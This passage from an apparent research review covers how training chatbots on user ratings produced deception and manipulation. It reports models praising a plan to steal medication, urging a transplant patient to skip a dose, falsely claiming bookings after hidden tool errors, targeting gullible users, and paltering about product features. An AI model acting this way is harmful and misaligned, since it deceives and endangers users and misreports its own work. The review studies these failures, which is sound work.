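|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking assistance | 2 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | 2 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | 1 | 6.8 | 9.6 |

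In therapy talk, simulated users describe a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence, and a strong urge to give in to it. They rate a reply highly if it supports that urge. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

In booking assistance, users want a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The model tries to book through a software tool, which always returns an error that users cannot see. Users tend to give a low rating if the model mentions the error. In one conversation about an anniversary dinner, the trained model said it had reserved a table for 7:30, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user should book at all, or carried on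 as if it had never tried.

Simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right ask political questions in wording that reveals their views. The model tended to agree with them before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme positions, such as praise for rule by force.

Users in the action-advice setting are deciding whether to do something harmful for the first time. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a single dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection. The trained model suggested taking a break and trusting the body. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free, and the model replied enthusiastically. More generally, the model learned to leave out the risks, which made users go ahead much more often.

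The reward for this advice came from later feedback in the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to act on the advice, and the simulation drew the user's decision at random based on that estimate. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the model's next reply more highly. Training on both replies therefore took one consequence of the advice into account, but only an immediate, pleasant one. The conversation with the transplant patient ended long before the body could have rejected the organ. The somewhat longer horizon did not remove the problem, and it provided part of the incentive to give this advice.

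Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 turns. This made training unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly beyond the level seen with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method, so these runs do little to settle the wider dispute about longer horizons.

### When the rater cannot see everything

The booking users can be manipulated for a different reason than the therapy users. They want an honest assistant but, like any real user in their position, they cannot see that the booking failed, and they rate the assistant before they get to the restaurant.

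Lang and colleagues describe this problem mathematically. For each possible course of events, they compare the true return, which is how good the events are for the person, with the apparent return, which is how good the person would expect them to be given only what they can observe. The difference is called the overestimation error if the apparent return is higher and the underestimation error if it is lower. Averaging these four quantities over everything a policy might do gives their values for the policy as a whole.

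Ordinary RLHF assumes that people's choices reflect true returns. When they reflect apparent returns instead, training with unlimited comparisons favors the policy that looks best. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return.

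Overjustification can be harmful even though the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the full hour on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

Their theorem assumes that the same state of the world always looks the same to the rater, and that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with apparent returns as the rewards. Under these assumptions, a policy that maximizes apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that maximizes true return but not apparent return.

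The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the policy that is best, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the policy that looks best must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with the higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true return is called overjustification.

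### A hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The person sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Hiding a failure this way loses 1 more point, because the person dislikes being uninformed.

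Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. If both seem equally likely, the outcome appears to be worth −2, the average of the two. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it looks better.

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return |
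|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The best policy tries the installation and logs any error, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5 points. A more suspicious rater could prevent it. If the rater believes with probability s that a silent log conceals a failure, the log appears to be worth 1 − 6s. This falls below −4 only when s is greater than 5/6, so the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that the agent was hiding a failure.

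Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best choice, with a true return of 1, but the rater estimates its return at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the likely error has a true return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. RLHF therefore selects the
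second policy, and the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to show the rater that it hid nothing.

Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for what the rater cannot see. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the case with equal suspicion because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so developers cannot learn from the ratings that the rater dislikes the suppression. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about things they have not seen, which is hard to learn in practice.

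The booking model's lies fit the definition of deceptive inflation because users overestimated what it had done and their ratings rose. But the theorem does not strictly cover those lies, because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that report the results of their own actions to people. The booking model's habit of carrying on as if there had been no error is a closer match to the theorem.

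Their analysis also suggests why raters' beliefs about the policy may become outdated during training. If a rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true returns would be equal on average. But a rater who has learned to trust an honest assistant may still trust it after training has changed its behavior.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Not all real therapy users would reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with others who gave high ratings to sensible advice. The model could tell the two groups apart by reading a short profile of each user, similar to the memory that some chatbots keep. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the profiles, describing the gameable users as gullible or dependent and the rest as independent.

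When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while responding normally to everyone else. For example, the researchers gave it two almost identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had shouted at a cook and then snapped at his wife. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When it described him as easily influenced, the model told him to yell more often.

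Williams and colleagues report the ratings that each group gave:

| Therapy model | Gameable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The model trained only with gameable users was terrible for everyone else, which a developer with a mixed population of users would notice immediately. The model trained with 2% gameable users pleased both gameable and non-gameable users more than the original model had, although it pleased the gameable users less than the model trained only on them did.

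The average rating, weighted by the two groups' shares of the population, rose from about 6.7 to 7.1. Almost 90% of this increase came from the other users. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a modest improvement with an apparently innocent explanation.

The selection step probably helped gameable users influence training despite their small number. Training uses only the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, and gameable users gave low ratings to the original model's sensible advice and high ratings to harmful replies. If the researchers selected from all conversations together, as their pseudocode describes, 2% of users could have provided up to about a third of the desirable or undesirable examples in a round. A method that learned equally from every rating might need more gameable users, or more training, to reach the same result.

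Reviewers were concerned that the profiles made the task too easy, since the word "gullible" nearly reveals which users are gameable. The researchers therefore ran further experiments in which half of the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was the user's favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the profiles about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

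In other experiments, the model had no user profile and had to identify gameable users from the conversation. It did well when the opening messages differed noticeably, but struggled with subtle differences unless it also saw the user's response to its first reply. It could also use that response when the opening messages were identical, but it made more mistakes. In these harder cases, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

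Paid annotators are less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. A product that remembers each user gives the model much more information it could use to target them.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior without giving up user feedback. They first added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. This had little effect, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples, possibly because general examples of good behavior do not contradict the specific lesson that certain users like harmful replies.

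They also had GPT-4o-mini check the highly rated conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a list of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used rejected conversations as examples of undesirable behavior. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case and none eliminated it.

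The filter stopped the booking model from claiming that it had made reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one example, a user wanted a pass to an international film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model trained without a filter made up ticket details. The model trained with a filter did not mention the error, agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first.

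This is harder to detect than a false reservation, because a user who has no table will eventually find out, while one who decides against the festival may never learn that anything went wrong. The filter missed many such replies even though its input included the failed booking and its instructions were to treat hidden errors as deception.

Filtering failed differently in therapy talk and political questions, where it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations but the model still learned to produce harmful ones. The remaining examples were borderline, and the more indulgent ones presumably still received higher ratings. The model seems to have extended that pattern beyond anything it saw in the filtered data. If so, removing the worst examples is not enough when ratings still favor the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

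In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after developers remove one form of manipulation. Carroll also says that every remedy failed, whereas the paper calls the remedies partly effective. An audience member suggested training a model to recognize users who can be manipulated and excluding their feedback. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the chatbots could sometimes name the traits that mattered, but the team had not tested it.

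### Benchmarks that barely moved

Williams and colleagues checked whether a developer could have detected the problem with standard tests. Two of the tests came from the sycophancy study by Sharma and colleagues. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. In the third test, RealToxicityPrompts, the model completes 400 sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

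| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

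The scores for the booking model and the therapy model with 2% gameable users hardly changed, and those for the action-advice model improved. A careful developer might have noticed a problem with the therapy model trained only with gameable users, because its scores for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity both rose by half. Adding safety data made the problem harder to find, because it pushed all three of that model's scores well below those of the original model while the model still gave harmful advice in therapy conversations.

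The harmful behavior spread beyond the situations used in training. The action-advice model also lied consistently about bookings, and booking users rated it 7.7 on average, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The benchmarks did not detect this because they contain no failed bookings and no profiles of people who trust everything a chatbot tells them. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

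The researchers also asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the user's profile, that methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Explicit plans to exploit someone rarely appeared. The researchers had to use an unusually insistent prompt to get detailed reasons, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, so these examples cannot establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone. They suggest that a developer who searched the reasoning for openly malicious plans would miss most of the harmful cases.

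### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

An obvious objection is that the researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful advice, so it is unsurprising that training produced it. The simulations also left out much of what might discourage harmful behavior, since real booking tools rarely fail every time and people who take bad advice often regret it quickly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points. The study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but it provides no estimate of how common such feedback is.

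They reply that the feedback does not have to be typical. If even a small share of real users reward harmful replies, the 2% result suggests that a model could learn to find and target them. They consider such users plausible, because some people like having their views confirmed, some harms appear only later, and users do not see everything a chatbot does. A few people might also reward bad behavior on purpose. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically in conversations about addiction or skipped medication.

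The 2% result is a good answer to the claim that the users were too unusual to matter. It is less convincing as a prediction about products, because it depends on more than the number of gameable users. In the main experiment, those users always rewarded harmful replies, and their profiles reliably identified them. Real people are less consistent, and many never rate anything. The experiments with subtler clues address only part of this concern. Half of their users were gameable, so none of them tested a 2% minority that was also hard to recognize.

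The booking result depends less on unusual users, since it requires only that people prefer good news and cannot immediately check it. This is often true when a chatbot acts on their behalf. It is still unknown how often a real model would learn to lie in this situation, because most bookings succeed and a user who discovers a false one can complain or leave.

Williams and colleagues also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. They call it a conservative estimate because annotators should be harder to exploit than users. That support has weakened because the critique, which Carroll later helped to write, traced much of the question-answering result to missing text.

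They also note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts involve products from some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. That is a reason to investigate those products, but companion chatbots differ from other assistants in many other ways, including their users and purpose. Better evidence must come from products whose developers have described both the training and its effects, such as Meta's chatbots and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

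## Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome is known

A person who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. Liang and colleagues at Princeton University had people consult a shopping chatbot and rate it, then rate it again after finding out whether the product they had chosen was suitable. A model trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 before people learned the outcome and 2.65 after. A model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after.

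Liang and colleagues presented an early version at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024 and described the remedy as simply delaying the feedback. The final paper appeared in *Findings of ACL*, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2026.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang and colleagues divide events into two phases. First the person talks to the chatbot, and then the person acts, for example by buying a television. The hindsight value is the total reward that the person actually gets in the second phase:

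hindsight value = Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Someone who has just finished the conversation does not know this total and can only estimate it. The estimate is the foresight value:

foresight value = Σ (probability the person assigns to situation s) × (expected utility in s)

The probabilities come from the person's beliefs at the end of the conversation, which the chatbot has just helped to form. The chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value either by helping the person make a better choice or by making the same choice look better.

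In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but all three on offer are 4K. The model trained on immediate feedback says two of them are 8K, and the customer buys the cheaper of the two for $1,021. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to this customer and an unsuitable one −1, and the conversation leaves the customer 90% sure of having found the right one. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A truthful answer would have led to no purchase, which is worth 0. A rating based on foresight would therefore be 0.8 higher for the false answer than for the truthful one, although the false answer's true value is −1.

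The customer in this example reasons correctly from what the chatbot said, so more careful raters would not solve the problem unless they could check the facts. The customer cannot see the outcome because it has not happened yet, whereas Lang and colleagues' raters could not see part of what had already happened.

The account assumes that people judge by the results they expect. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption in a different setting. It argues that people comparing unfinished sequences of actions imagine how each is likely to turn out, and can prefer one even if neither has earned any reward yet.

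Liang and colleagues propose replacing the person's probabilities with those of a simulator, which they call a world model. If the simulator's prompt leaves out the conversation, what the chatbot says cannot change the simulator's probabilities about the products. They call the resulting quantity the expected hindsight value, and the training method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

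### Simulating the purchase

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the ones they were training, to play the customer. To produce one training example:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer decides in each shop whether to buy one of three products or nothing.
3. The simulator reveals how the decision turned out, for example whether the television is 8K.
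4. The customer says which shop gave better service.

The researchers left out the third step for the model trained on immediate feedback. They trained two chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with both PPO and DPO. For each chatbot, they collected 11,000 comparisons and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

Each product had eight features and a price. The chatbot could usually see all the features, though some were marked as unspecified. The customer could not see the features or, in some scenarios, the prices. In most of the hindsight experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, which the paper calls partial hindsight. With oracle hindsight, they received full information.

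The researchers measured success by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored 1 if the customer didn't care about price. If the customer did care, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 for a suitable product when the cheapest one was $400 would score 400/500 = 0.8.

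An average score below zero means customers would have done better to buy nothing. The average usually can't reach 1, because in some scenarios no product is suitable and the best possible score is 0. The measure is also crude about losses, since a mistake lowers the score by the same amount on a $300 phone as on an $1,800 television.

### Ratings rose while customers did worse

During training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their utility fell. The final results for Llama-2-7B were as follows, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

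| Training method | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No customer can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. They still gave the chatbot a rating equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5. The model trained with hindsight got about 3.8, so here better advice came with lower satisfaction.

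PPO with immediate feedback produced significantly lower utility than DPO and a wider gap between ratings and utility. PPO keeps generating and scoring new responses, which may give it more opportunities to find replies that please customers for the wrong reasons.

Liang and colleagues also built a restaurant adviser and an online course adviser, and report that hindsight training substantially improved on RLHF in all three settings. The two additional settings closely resemble the first. In all three, the adviser has a list of eight attributes, such as whether a restaurant serves fresh pasta or a course offers a certificate. Each attribute is present, absent or unspecified, and the customer wants to know about one or two of them. The results therefore do not depend on anything peculiar to electronics, but they provide little evidence about advice for which no such list exists.

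This narrow training also affected performance on other tasks. Training on immediate feedback made the models less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while hindsight training made them more accurate. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which asks models to recognize invented content, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after hindsight training. These are yes-or-no judgments, so the original model was not much better than chance.

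### What training changed in the chatbot's answers

The same research group later examined these models' statements more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) to find out whether the models had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

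Each of the 1,200 test scenarios had three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. Another language model classified what the chatbot said. The table shows how often each chatbot claimed the product had the feature.

| Information given to the chatbot | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
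|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The chatbot made some false claims before training, but training on immediate feedback made them several times as common. After training, it usually said that a product had the feature a customer wanted, so the customer could learn very little from hearing it.

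To compare these statements with what the model "believed", the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about each fact and took the probability of its answer as the belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims depend entirely on its beliefs, whether it reports them or consistently states the opposite. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model could still pick out the right answer when asked directly, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth. However, the index adds little to the table, because the claims of a chatbot that says yes to nearly everything will correlate weakly with any belief.

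They also counted several kinds of misleading language. Paltering increased the most, by 57.8%. It means using true statements to create a false impression, as when a salesperson mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%.

Paltering also became more harmful. In a regression that held the other kinds of misleading language constant, it was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. A warning against outright invention would therefore not cover some of the most damaging replies.

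The counts of misleading language are less reliable than the figures for false claims. People who labeled such language agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did the counting matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases. The increases were also much smaller on a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles, at about 8% to 10% for each kind of misleading language.

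### Two hundred people and two chatbots

All these results come from simulated customers. To see how real people would respond, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through the survey site Prolific. They chose ten shopping scenarios at random from the test set and assigned 20 people to each. Half of each group used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on partial hindsight.

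Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot about that feature or the price before deciding. The chatbot gave prewritten answers. After choosing a product or deciding not to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers said whether they would keep the product or return it. The researchers used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

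| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points. With 100 people in each group and the spread of ratings the paper reports, the standard error of this difference is about 0.14, so the ratings show no clear difference between the chatbots. A company that compared them by asking customers to rate the service would have found nothing wrong. If it had simply picked the chatbot with the higher average, it would have chosen the one whose customers did worse than people who bought nothing.

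The other differences are far too large to be chance variation among participants (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for both the hindsight rating and utility). But these p-values account only for variation among the 200 participants, not among scenarios, and participants saw only ten scenarios with prepared answers. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80% of the scenarios, and the hindsight-trained chatbot in none. Another ten scenarios might have produced a somewhat larger or smaller difference, although the hindsight-trained chatbot did better in most of those tested.

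Higher immediate ratings were associated with higher utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but there was no significant relationship among those who used the other chatbot (p = 0.47). People can apparently judge advice reasonably well if the facts in it are true. As in the damp-wall example, a correlation found for one model may not hold for another.

The human study shows that immediate ratings did not distinguish good advice from bad. It cannot show that training weakened the correlation, because no participant used the chatbot as it was before training. The evidence that training made the advice worse still comes from the simulations.

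### Would real ratings have had the same effect?

The simulated customers strongly preferred the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but the 200 people rated the two chatbots equally. The comparison is imperfect because the largest simulated differences come from Llama-2-7B and the people used Llama-3-8B. Still, training on real customers' ratings might have rewarded false claims less than the simulation did. It probably would not have discouraged false claims, though, since people who had heard them were just as satisfied.

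Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer in a separate study. They took ten scenarios from the training data and had 30 people compare the two shops in each. The simulated customer picked the majority's choice in all ten and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. A simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it on all ten in about 6% of such tests.

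Majorities are also easier to predict than individuals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well language models could predict individual evaluators' judgments. Without examples of an evaluator's past judgments, the models were right 45% of the time about harmlessness and 50% about helpfulness, where guessing would give 33%. Adding examples raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) found limitations in predicting the evaluations of both individual learners and groups. The shopping task may be easier because the customer has one explicit requirement, and a reply either appears to meet it or does not.

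### When the simulated outcome is wrong

It would be hard to build a simulator that predicts consequences accurately, but Liang and colleagues argue that it need not be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. The simulator's input does not include the conversation, so a chatbot cannot cause errors in its predictions by talking more persuasively.

They tested this by using Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, as its own simulator in place of the 70-billion-parameter model. With PPO, utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so the weaker simulator kept most of the benefit. However, it only had to work out whether a product had a particular feature, which is a different kind of problem from predicting how a customer's knee will feel after six months of a recommended exercise.

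The argument also leaves out the customer's decision, which comes between the reply and the outcome. A chatbot that cannot influence the simulator can still influence this decision, and it may learn to steer customers toward products the simulator overrates.

Suppose that 30% of televisions with no listed resolution are 8K, but the simulator assumes 80%. Buying one has a true expected utility of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the customer should not buy it. In the simulation, the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training rewards the chatbot for getting customers to buy these televisions. If a truthful answer would put them off, the chatbot again has an incentive to give a false one, even though it never influenced the simulator's beliefs.

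For the claim to hold, the simulator's errors must not systematically favor choices that the chatbot can talk people into, and the simulated customer must respond to advice much as a real one would. The customer also remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so the outcome must affect the rating more than any charm or flattery in the conversation does.

The paper's formal result concerns a different question, which is how long the rater needs to wait. It assumes that the rater sees N steps of the future and chooses between outcomes according to a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The part of the future that the rater has not seen can then change the difference in value between two options by at most

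γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. Ratings therefore approach the judgment of someone who has seen all the consequences, provided they are given late enough. The formula does not account for errors in the simulator.

Buyers often discover a purchase's faults quickly, but *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) surveys effects that take much longer to appear. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Asking those specialists about a single answer a week later would probably not have revealed this loss.

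### What partial hindsight leaves out

Buyers with partial hindsight learn about the product they bought but not about the ones they passed over. Liang and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot says that only A meets the requirement, and the customer buys it. By the paper's measure, the purchase scores 770/950 = 0.81. The customer has no reason to complain, because they find out that A's racks are adjustable but not that B's are too.

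People who buy nothing learn even less. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no product is suitable, the customer leaves and never discovers the mistake. Oracle hindsight would reveal both errors, but real shoppers rarely get a full account of what they could have bought. Training on their later ratings could therefore make chatbots too discouraging, or lead them to mention only one safe option.

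The drop in the human study's ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 may reflect more than disappointment with the product. A participant who learned that the television was not 8K also learned that the chatbot had said something false, and may have lowered the rating partly for that reason. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which honest advice led to a bad outcome by chance.

Participants also did not experience the consequences themselves. They earned $1.10 for a study of about five minutes, the researchers assigned them requirements, and the televisions were imaginary. Reading that a product is unsuitable is quicker and clearer than owning one that is slightly disappointing, which is what usually happens.

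In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a real book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the catalog was secretly sponsored. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using the search engine. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but no more confident that the book would suit them.

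Participants could exchange the book for $1. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups exposed to persuasion. Between 30% and 39% had kept the book at first, so most of those people stayed with their choice. This reaction is much milder than the regret in the television study, but the participants had learned only that someone had steered them. They had not read the book, and a randomly sponsored book might still suit them. The experiment also used prompts to make the chatbots persuasive, so it provides no evidence about training on ratings.

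### Later uses of hindsight

Several projects have since trained models with information that arrives after a response, though mostly over very short periods. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judging model reads an assistant's response and what came next, such as the user's reply or the output of a software tool. If this shows how the response could have been better, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. A failed command or a user's correction is evidence about a consequence, but a user who replies with thanks may know no more about the outcome than someone who clicks a thumbs up.

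*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments, including an online shop. It scores each recorded action twice, once with only the information available at the time and once with the result visible. Because the action is the same both times, the difference between the scores shows how seeing the result changes the assessment. In the shop, the result of opening a product is the page that appears next. No person rates the actions or uses the products.

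Judging by results can also reward luck. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) notes that the usual methods treat two attempts with the same outcome identically, even if one was based on a well-founded belief and the other on a guess. A chatbot that guessed correctly that a television was 8K would get the same credit as one that had checked. Over many examples, guesses would sometimes be wrong and lower the average reward, but the feedback on any single success does not show whether the chatbot guessed or checked.

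Outcomes are easier to use for testing than for training. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores product-search assistants by regret, which is roughly how far a result falls short of the best one available. Qwen 3.5 Flash had short, cheap conversations but higher regret than the best model, Llama 4 Maverick, because it did not always identify what the user wanted.

Evidence from actual users is harder to collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations for people who said they regretted acting on a chatbot's guidance. Its criteria exclude regret about technical problems and factual errors, so it would not count a customer who came back to complain about a television falsely described as 8K. The search also misses people who never returned to tell the chatbot what happened.

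No one seems to have trained a language model on ratings that real customers gave after using what they had bought. That experiment would test the central idea of RLHS without relying on a simulator, but it would take months, and many customers would never answer the request for a later rating.

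## Meta's training on emoji reactions and engagement

Meta has described two systems that it trained and tested on users of its products. In the first, it trained the model behind its Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart reactions. Heart reactions rose by up to 28%, but the model scored lower on helpfulness and started saying goodbye in the middle of conversations. In the second, Meta trained chatbots that play characters and judged each new version by how much people used it over the following week. Usage rose with most versions, but not with one that the reward model had scored unusually highly.

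### Choosing the heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators are a poor substitute for users, because annotators follow guidelines that reflect the researchers' idea of a good answer, which may differ from what users want.

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Hearts are most common when people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often give them at the end of a conversation.

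Meta also had data on thumbs up and thumbs down. To choose among the three reactions, the researchers used a logistic regression to test which were associated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They controlled for factors including how many prompts the person wrote and how many images they requested on the first day. Hearts had the strongest positive association with retention, thumbs up had a weaker positive association, and thumbs down had a negative one.

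This regression compares different people, so it does not show that getting someone to press more hearts makes that person come back. Suppose that 20% of new users are enthusiasts, of whom 10% press a heart and 60% return. Of the other users, 1% press a heart and 20% return. Then 49% of those who pressed a heart return, compared with 27% of those who did not, even though pressing a heart does not affect whether anyone returns in this example. A model that doubled the number of hearts would not change retention. Controlling for first-day use removes this problem only to the extent that first-day use measures enthusiasm.

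Retention is also an uncertain measure of benefit. People return to a chatbot that helped them, but they may also return out of habit or loneliness, or because an earlier answer did not work. Someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back. Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimize true satisfaction and call the heart a practical proxy.

### Predicting hearts

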